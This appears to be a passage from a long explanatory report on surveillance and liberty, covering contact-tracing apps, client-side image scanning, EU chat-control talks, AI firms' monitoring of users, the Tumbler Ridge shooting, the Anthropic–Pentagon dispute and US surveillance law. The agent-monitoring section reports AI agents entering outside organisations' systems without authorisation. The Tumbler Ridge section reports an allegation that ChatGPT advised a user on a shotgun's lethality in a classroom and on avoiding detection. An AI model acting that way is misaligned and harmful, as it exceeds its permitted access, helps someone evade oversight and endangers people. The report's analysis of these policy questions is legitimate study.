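Singapore's app, TraceTogether, also exchanged changing identifiers over Bluetooth. But the health ministry issued these identifiers and held the key that linked them to phone numbers. When infected users uploaded their records, officials could work out whom they had met. According to Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, phones and tokens stored the records encrypted, deleted them after 25 days and collected no location data. About 78 per cent of residents had joined by then.

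Ministers had told the public that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the data would be used in criminal investigations. The government answered that the police could obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, told parliament the next day that he had not been thinking of the criminal procedure code when he gave his earlier assurance. A member of the opposition asked why nobody in the government had corrected that assurance for months (Workers' Party, 2021).

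After a public outcry, parliament restricted police access in February to seven categories of serious crime, including murder and terrorism (Mothership, a Singapore news site, 2021). The government later said that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020 (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). This was function creep, the use of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose, although a single murder inquiry is far from general surveillance. The police already had the power to obtain such data when the app appeared, so extending the app's use didn't require passing a new law or breaking an existing one.

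China's health codes gave officials much more control. An app showed a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could bar its holder from public transport and public places. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at four rural banks in Henan province were travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes, which were meant for infected people and their close contacts. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes travellers who could not leave Zhengzhou station because their codes changed when they scanned a sign there.

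The story became national news, and the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials. The authorities said two of the officials had decided to issue the codes without authorisation and ordered the other three to do it. They did not explain in their announcement how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. Three weeks later, more depositors found their codes had turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many codes turned green again as soon as their owners called the city's hotline.

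The table separates what the design of each system allowed from what restrained the officials who ran it.

| | England and Wales | Singapore | Zhengzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identified contacts or assigned a status | The user's own phone | Health officials, after an infected user uploaded records | Government computers |
| What officials could learn from the central system | Almost nothing about who had met whom | Whom an infected user had met | A person's identity, health status and scans of public codes |
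| Easiest way to misuse it | Replace the software | Demand a phone or token during an investigation | Change a chosen person's code |
| Main restraint on officials | The design, and Apple and Google's control of it | Law and public criticism | Party discipline and press attention |

The two local officials in Henan could not have abused the Apple-Google system to single out 1,317 depositors, because it had no central computer that assigned a status to a named person. Singapore's police would also have learned less from a suspect's phone with that system, since the phone would have held random identifiers that no ministry could turn into names. By comparing two suspects' phones, the police might still have shown that the two had met.

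But the Chinese government could have used the other system but did not want it. A good design protects people from officials who quietly misuse a system and from police who find a new use for old data. It offers much less protection against a government that can order everyone to install different software. The British government first built an app that sent contact data to a central server, then abandoned it in June 2020, partly because it worked badly under the restrictions on iPhones. Two American companies thus prevented an elected government from collecting the data it wanted. The result was good for privacy, but the public had no vote in the decision, and the companies could have decided differently.

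### Whoever controls the list

In August 2021 Apple announced a system similar to SecureDNA that would look for photographs of child abuse. Before an iPhone uploaded a picture to iCloud, the phone would calculate the picture's fingerprint and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations would supply the list, and Apple would blind it so that users could not read it. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 pictures had matched. It could then decrypt low-resolution copies of those pictures, and an employee would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

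The design would have kept most users' pictures hidden from Apple's reviewers, and the threshold would have prevented a few accidental matches from exposing anybody. Many security researchers still opposed it, because the software could not distinguish abuse images from other images. If somebody added the fingerprint of a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest, the same phones would search for that too, and their owners would have no way to know. Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add other material and would accept only fingerprints supplied by at least two organisations in different countries. The second safeguard was better because it did not depend on Apple's willingness to refuse governments, although two allied governments could still have worked around it.

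The system also had a technical weakness. Apple's fingerprints had to stay the same when someone cropped or compressed a picture, which made it easier to create a harmless picture with the same fingerprint as another. Researchers produced such pairs within weeks. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained the decision with much the same argument its critics had made, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance of other kinds.

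The European Union has debated a similar question for more than four years. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for abuse images and for grooming, in which adults try to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, named after the critics' term for the plan, these orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. A service can scan such messages only by checking them on the user's device, as Apple planned to do with photographs. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. In October 2025 the Danish government, then leading the talks among member states, gave up on a compromise and proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

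Voluntary scanning caused a separate dispute. From 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. In July, 311 members voted against the exemption and 228 in favour, yet it was reinstated that month. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls the way this was done a procedural trick. According to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026), companies may now scan until 2028.

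Negotiators from the Parliament, the Commission and the member states met again on 29 September. They agreed on a new EU centre against child abuse but not on private messages. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credits public pressure and the Parliament's firmness for stopping a deal, though he has long campaigned against the plan and has an interest in saying so. By then neither the Parliament nor the member states wanted to scan end-to-end encrypted messages. They still disagreed about unencrypted ones, and about whether an order could cover part of a service or only individual suspects.

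Negotiators had still not reached an agreement in early December 2026, and the next round was due on 8 December. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, which summarises a report by the German outlet heise online, says that the Irish government, now leading the talks for the member states, wanted to make the voluntary exemption permanent. Orders to scan could also cover "specific parts of a service" and look for new images as well as known ones. Depending on the service, a part might contain a handful of suspects or millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

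More than 600 scientists had just published an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that they consider even the fingerprints of known images unreliable and easy to get around. They say nobody can currently build a system that detects new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a service that carried 100 million harmless pictures a day would wrongly flag a million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse material online, disagrees. Its chief technology officer has called such objections misconceptions about how detection works, and its head of policy thinks the abuse is too widespread for police to look only at individual suspects. She has a point, since much of the abuse happens among people police have no reason to suspect, but this does not reduce the number of false alarms.

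A compromised list of forbidden DNA sequences would do far less damage to political freedom than a compromised list of forbidden pictures, even if the cryptography were identical. People express political and religious opinions in messages and photographs, but hardly ever in DNA orders. A government that captured SecureDNA's list could commit serious abuses, such as blocking a rival country's research or finding out which laboratories were working on a particular vaccine, but it could not use the list to find its critics.

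Several safeguards could make a secret list harder to abuse. The system could require independent groups to approve every entry, as in Apple's plan. The operator could publish a fingerprint of the list, so anyone could confirm that every device used the same version. Outside experts could inspect the entries in private. But none of these would stop a legislature from lawfully adding a new category, and in many countries a law could forbid the operator from disclosing the change. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" about the ideal flow of information their tools can enforce.

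### Which acts a rule can define

Private monitoring works best when a rule can describe the forbidden thing exactly. The genome of a known virus is a good example, because two honest experts will agree on whether a sequence matches it, and harmless DNA very rarely matches by chance. A rule can also set a quantity, so that an inspector can check whether more than 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, or whether a data centre has more chips than its licence allows, without learning what its customers calculate. Trask and colleagues mention research on confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design, which would help with disarmament treaties because states keep such designs secret.

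Even the DNA case will become less clear-cut. Baum and colleagues expect their system to weaken gradually as AI designs proteins that resemble nothing on a list. Experts would then disagree more often about whether a sequence was dangerous.

Preparation for an attack is much harder to define. Someone who rents a garage, reads about influenza and buys an incubator may be planning mass murder, starting a company or teaching himself biology. None of these acts is forbidden, and even together they are usually harmless. Their danger depends on the person's purpose, which software would have to infer from messages, purchases and movements. Cryptography could let the software do this without showing the data to an official, but only until the software raised an alarm.

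Encryption does not reduce the number of false alarms either. The software in the earlier example, which checked 300 million people throughout their waking hours, would still raise 288,000 a day if the data were encrypted. Officials would see far less than in an ordinary surveillance state, but they would have to look at each flagged moment closely enough to decide whether it was innocent.

Software that judges purpose also has no list of what it looks for that a citizen or a court could read. Its criteria are encoded in millions of numerical parameters, and an update could make it more likely to flag people who attend protests without anyone having written a rule about protests. Output verification could prove that the approved software had run correctly, but not that it had flagged the right people. Because the data would be encrypted, journalists and auditors would also find it harder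 to notice its mistakes.

This limits Bostrom's use of structured transparency as an answer to turnkey totalitarianism. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would make it harder for one bad government to repurpose his High-tech Panopticon. But a system that must recognise any preparation for any catastrophe needs a very broad definition of what to look for, which is easy to stretch. The method is far more convincing for checking DNA orders or counting chips at a choke point, where it can protect honest customers.

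Requests to AI models are somewhere between the two. A company can define fairly precisely what counts as asking for the steps to make a known nerve agent, but whether a question about growing a virus is dangerous often depends on who is asking and what they asked before.

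## Monitoring AI developers, users and agents

To stop someone from growing a virus with a chatbot's help, a government could monitor the company that trained the chatbot or the person using it. It could also monitor agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, since the user may leave some of the work to one. Inspecting the company mostly affects the liberty of its managers and engineers, whereas reading users' questions affects a large share of the public. Monitoring agents also affects users, because an agent's records are largely about its user.

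### Inspecting a few companies

The European Union has some of the broadest powers over AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

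The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. In late September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

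An auditor mostly checks what a company has already done, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine a model before its release. In September Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, as part of its chief executive's call to slow the pace of AI development, and OpenAI said it would admit them too. Either company could change its mind, and an evaluator who needs a company's permission for access has a reason to avoid displeasing it. The Commission does not need such permission, though it still needs staff who understand the models as well as the developers do.

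Inspecting companies threatens freedom much less than watching a population. A company has trade secrets but no private life, and it can afford lawyers. False alarms are also rarer because there is less to inspect. If inspectors examined ten developers every month and raised a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, they would raise about one a year. The same error rate in a single check of 300 million people would put three million innocent people under suspicion.

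The intrusion is small only if inspectors do not read users' conversations, which the same companies store, and only while a few companies control the dangerous models. Open-weight models have been following within months. Governments also exempt themselves, as in the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight, and these are the systems a government could most easily turn against its own citizens.

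### Treaties against superintelligence

Some people think inspection cannot make the most advanced AI safe, and want states to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Their proposals differ greatly in how much monitoring they specify. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement is a few lines long and does not specify how the ban would be enforced.

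Barnett and Scher propose an international halt and want states to build the means for it, which they call an "Off Switch", before they need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute (MIRI), went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), proposing that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China.

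| Proposal | Chips | Research | Individual researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not specified | A ban on developing superintelligence | Not specified |
| "Off Switch" | Governments can track and restrict them | Leaves further controls as a question for study | Not settled |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Monitoring of anyone with more than eight | A ban on publishing more powerful or efficient methods | No detailed scheme |
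| MIRI's draft treaty | Monitoring of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Interviews, and checks on where AI researchers work |

The draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100 chips is nearly fifty times stricter than the new American limit for foreign data centres. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars, so inspectors would visit companies and universities but hardly any homes.

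Better training methods would undermine this limit too. The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a run that large. But if better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year, then after four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three weeks. The draft therefore restricts research as well.

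To enforce those restrictions, inspectors would have to read unpublished work and decide which ideas are forbidden. Many methods that make AI cheaper are ordinary software engineering, and a researcher can work out a new one on a whiteboard. Interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs would still be targeted surveillance, since it would cover one profession rather than the general population. But the state would be watching these researchers because of what they know, even though they had done nothing wrong.

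MIRI's team admits that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that new methods could weaken it. Barnett and Scher rate a halt, their preferred plan, as "Low" risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "Mid" risk for a bad lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They also rate today's light regulation "Mid" for lock-in, so by their estimate the treaty would offer no clear protection against lasting oppression.

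### How companies watch their users

A treaty of this kind would still let people use existing models, including people who intend to misuse them. AI companies try to prevent misuse with classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and estimate whether they involve something forbidden. A classifier can block an answer or send the conversation to an employee. If it works well, employees see only a small share of conversations, but the classifier has to scan all of them, and it often can't determine with certainty why somebody asked.

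Identity checks make it easier to hold users responsible and to keep banned users from returning. Since 2025 OpenAI has required a government-issued identity document from organisations before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. But identity checks also attach names to questions that people may have asked only because they thought they were anonymous, such as questions about an illness or an abusive husband.

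Companies can limit this harm by checking only people who want dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of approved testers can use its full abilities. This resembles a licence for explosives, which burdens only people who want them. But the company decides who qualifies, and a researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to prove good intentions. Tiered access also works only if nobody else releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

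In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which studies how people use its models without showing employees individual conversations. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A model describes each remaining group and checks the description for private information.

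Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and reported that the system reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Clio can reveal a new kind of fraud involving hundreds of accounts, even if no classifier was looking for it. But it would probably miss a lone attacker, because it protects privacy by discarding groups of conversations that are too small. This safeguard hides unusual plots as well as unusual private problems, so a company that wants to find one dangerous person has to look at individuals.

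### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged messages from a Canadian user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, that referred to gun violence. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, decided against it and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself.

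OpenAI had concluded that the messages did not meet its standard for calling the police, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The company later apologised for not reporting the threat, according to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon. In Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*, Marc Miller, the minister responsible for online safety, called the failure "fundamentally a human error", since the software had flagged her and people had chosen not to report her.

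In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were exchanges from the case. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the article alleges that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing the company for negligence. If the exchanges are genuine, part of the problem was what the model said, which a company can correct without telling the police anything about its users.

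Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI to police in June 2025 would have saved the eight people. Police would have had eight months to investigate, and the RCMP, Canada's national police, said after the shooting that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. The report might have changed how they saw that history, or it might have led only to one more visit.

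### Should companies have to tell the police?

Only the company could have connected the messages to an account, and its employees were worried enough to debate calling the police. Solomon argued that internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact police. Such rules have precedents. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Canadian internet companies already have to report child abuse images they find.

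A therapist, however, has met the patient and can ask questions, while a company's reviewer has only a page of text that might come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or somebody joking. A violent message matters mainly because of what its author intends to do, whereas an image of child abuse is usually illegal whatever the sender meant.

Geist (2026), a professor of internet law at the University of Ottawa, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their customers more closely, and that a low reporting threshold could bring the police to innocent people's doors. He added that the same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot.

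Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police can send them many more innocent people to investigate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a killing. With a strict threshold, the company reports nine of the ten, along with one in ten thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 innocent people. With a looser threshold, it reports all ten plotters, along with one in a thousand of the others, or about 10,000 innocent people. To catch one more plotter, the police have to investigate about 9,000 more innocent people. That might be justified if each report led to a short, friendly visit, but it would be harder to justify if armed officers came. People who feared a visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else could steer them towards help.

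The privacy objection is weaker for conversations that employees have already read. OpenAI was monitoring its users before the shooting, so a duty to report what its reviewers had found would have reduced privacy less than a duty to search. But a company penalized for not reporting has a reason to report almost anything. It also has a reason to review fewer conversations, because it cannot be blamed for failing to report what it never saw. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to require companies to search as well.

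Canada's government has so far preferred transparency. Solomon said in April that "hard cases make bad laws". In June the government introduced Bill C-34, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), which would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have measures for intervening in a crisis. Social media companies would have to disclose how often they tell police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person, and the criteria, "if any", by which they decide to. A company without such criteria would only have to say so. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* describes this disclosure as a duty for all regulated services, which include chatbots.

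The bill also states that companies need not search proactively for content. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that later regulations could create an exception by requiring technology that stops people from uploading child abuse images. Geist had asked for much the same approach, arguing that a minister should not have to meet executives to learn a company's safety policies. Published criteria would let the public argue about the threshold before the next attack. An attacker could also learn from them what to avoid saying, so the bill keeps the circumstances of individual reports out of the published version.

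Critics think it would still encourage too much surveillance. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will push companies to do more than the law requires. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association made a similar argument about speech to a parliamentary committee on 24 November, as CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026) reports. The association also objected that the bill leaves much to future regulations, which could presumably include what a chatbot company must do in an emergency. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

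British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants the Criminal Code changed so that AI companies are clearly accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), thinks existing offences will be adequate once Bill C-34 adds legal duties. The bill was still in committee in late November, so the case has not led to any new Canadian rule.

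OpenAI has set up direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, reviewed past cases and changed how it assesses threats. Police say every company asked for information about the shooting has complied. But The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order for documents from the province's privacy commissioner. Closer cooperation with police has therefore come sooner than outside scrutiny of how OpenAI handles users' data.

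### Watching machines instead of people

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Most of the known cases happened while the companies were testing or training their models. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI was running the test, so it could have monitored these agents as closely as it liked without intruding on any customer.

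Monitoring AI agents may offer a way to be safer without watching people. Developers can record everything an agent does in a test, and software can read the records far faster than people can. Forbidden acts are also easier to define for an agent than for a human plotter, because the agent has permission to use only certain systems, and a monitor can check whether it has gone beyond them without establishing why. A false alarm might pause a task for a few minutes, which does far less harm than questioning an innocent person. In principle, a government could require close monitoring of all agents during development without monitoring the public.

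Monitoring AI without also monitoring its users becomes harder once people use agents in daily life. An agent that handles someone's post, appointments and bank account has to read them, and its records may describe that person's health, debts and friendships in more detail than a phone company's call records could. If a government could read the records of every agent, it could carry out mass surveillance while claiming to monitor only software. The records would also cover people who had no say in the matter, because an agent that reads its user's post reads what other people wrote.

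Companies could keep much of this private by recording which outside systems an agent used and whether it had permission, but not the message contents. They could also encrypt the full record and open it only after an incident, under rules like those proposed for structured transparency. Investigators would learn less about ordinary users, but they might need the contents to understand a serious failure.

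Records of permissions would mostly catch agents that exceed their instructions. They would reveal much less about an agent that follows a murderer's instructions, because the murderer might have authorised every action. To detect this, a monitor would have to judge what the user wanted, which again means watching a person. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer could also keep no records at all. Monitoring agents can therefore reduce the need to monitor people, but mainly when the danger comes from the agent rather than its user.

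### Anthropic and the Defense Department

An AI system that can find one forbidden act in millions of records can also find a government's critics. This possibility was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. According to the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

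Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that the word "lawful" gave too little protection. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he warned that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance, but they disagreed about what it included and who should decide. Anthropic's restriction covered only Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population.

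In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued, saying this was retaliation for its views on AI safety. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, agreed that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and struck down one of the designations. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

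On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law concerned its conduct, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

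The department has a fair point that voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company, and that soldiers need to know whether their software will work. But if Congress has not forbidden a kind of surveillance and courts have not stopped it, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle left. That obstacle is weak because the department can buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days of the break, and said that it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. The ruling makes such refusals riskier for other companies, since a supplier that openly limits the use of its product could lose much more than one contract.

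On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full appeals court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Even a victory for Anthropic would settle only whether the department may exclude a supplier in this way. The department's power to use AI to watch Americans would still depend on surveillance law.

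## Whether law can keep surveillance powers within bounds

A country that uses surveillance to protect itself from attackers also has to control the people who run the surveillance. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a general version of this problem. They argue that liberty needs both a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Their corridor lies between a state too weak to keep order, which they call an absent Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one that dominates its people, which they call a despotic Leviathan.

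The corridor differs from Suleyman's narrow path, despite the similar name, because it does not require the state to stay moderately weak. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) sets out the reasoning in a mathematical model. A ruling elite invests in the state's capacity, which provides useful services but also helps the elite control people. Citizens invest in their ability to organise. If one side starts far ahead, the other has little to gain from investing, so the country ends up with a weak state or a despotic one. If they start close together, each keeps investing to avoid falling behind, and both become strong. The book calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

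If this is right, a government could gain new powers against attackers without destroying liberty, as long as courts, newspapers and voters became stronger too. For example, people may be more willing to let the police use wiretaps if a court reviews them.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to AI that could match skilled people at most intellectual work. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It would make monitoring much cheaper, so governments would watch more and enforce laws more strictly. Many laws are tolerable only because police ignore small breaches. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. Regulators could demand full stops from every car because they could see exactly what the software did, and AI might make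 people's behaviour just as visible. But private groups could also use AI to weaken the state, by creating false identities and complicated financial structures faster than officials could untangle them.

Bullock and his co-authors recommend using privacy-preserving technology, keeping human officials responsible for AI decisions, and testing new institutions before a crisis. These suggestions are sensible but general, and the paper does not show how much of each would keep a country in the corridor.

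Nobody can currently show that law can keep surveillance powers within bounds, because nobody knows where those bounds are. *The Narrow Corridor* draws on many histories but does not measure the bounds. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, asked four AI models to score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade. The scores placed most countries roughly where the book would. However, changes in the state scores hardly correlated with changes in V-Dem, a large database of expert judgements about political systems, partly because the V-Dem measure covered only control of territory, which barely changes in an established state. The society scores matched V-Dem better, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because the models had probably learned from V-Dem's data.

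The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objects that the theory confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Even if every free country has a strong state and a strong society, a country could have both and still not be free. It is also too easy to say afterwards that a country that lost its liberty must have left the corridor. The theory gives a good reason to care about the balance of power, but a legislature cannot use it to judge whether a particular surveillance law is safe, because that depends on the law's safeguards.

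### Eight safeguards

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Police use records collected against terrorists to investigate protesters | Officials stretch the wording, or legislators add new purposes |
| Warrant | Agents search somebody without evidence against that person | The judge hears only the government's side, or the agency buys the data instead |
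| Separating collection from access | Staff browse an archive out of curiosity or spite | The archive already exists, so anyone who loosens the access rules can use it |
| Authorization by several parties | One official orders a search alone | The people who approve it all answer to the same boss |
| Independent inspection | An agency hides its violations | The government dismisses the inspectors or withholds records |
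| Deletion | A later government exploits old records | Agencies make exceptions or keep copies |
| Remedies | Officials break the rules without consequences | Victims never learn that anybody watched them |
| Expiry date | An emergency power becomes permanent through neglect | Legislators renew it in a hurry, or old orders outlive the law |

These safeguards depend on each other. A warrant rule does little unless an inspector can find out whether officials follow it and a court or legislature acts on the inspector's report. Additional safeguards, like repeated checks on a surveillance alarm, help most when they fail independently. Requiring three officials to approve a search gives little more protection than requiring one if the same president can dismiss all three.

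The United States has tried all eight, and leaks and lawsuits have made its record unusually easy to study.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 law

For much of the Cold War, hardly any of these safeguards applied to American intelligence agencies. In 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The files led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, a 15-year programme for disrupting political groups. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans in the United States, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate.

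The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters. Three telegraph companies had secretly given the government millions of private telegrams over about thirty years. The FBI had also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The agencies said they were looking for foreign influence, but nobody outside them checked whether their targets were connected to it.

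Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, an agency now generally needed an order from a special court, which required probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government. It may have scrutinized applications more closely than its refusal rate suggests. By the end of 2012 it had refused only 11 of about 33,900 applications, but its presiding judge reported that in three months of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially before the court approved them. Agencies may also have avoided requests they expected to lose.

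The court could not restrain a president who bypassed it. Weeks after the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept calls and emails between the United States and foreign countries without the court's orders. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. In 2008 Congress gave much of the programme a legal basis and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped.

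The main result was Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes it as retroactively legalizing the wiretapping. That is fair, although Congress also added court supervision, which the original programme lacked.

### From the 2013 disclosures to the 2020 lapse

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations, and a later amendment required the records to be "relevant". Congress had set a purpose, but from 2006 the secret court accepted that nearly everybody's telephone records were relevant, because investigators might need some of them later. This broad interpretation was secret, so voters could not object to it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of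 Americans. Clapper said it did not, then added "not wittingly". Edward Snowden's disclosures began three months later.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. The programme had also achieved little against terrorism. The following month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended this bulk collection. The Act also required the government to publish the secret court's important rulings, at least in summary, and it allowed outside lawyers to argue before the court in significant cases. These changes let people outside the government find out the next time a legal definition is stretched.

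Remedies were much weaker. No official went to prison over the programme, and in 2020 another appeals court upheld the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, the man who had sent money to al-Shabaab. The court agreed that the collection had been illegal and said it might have been unconstitutional, but found that the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.

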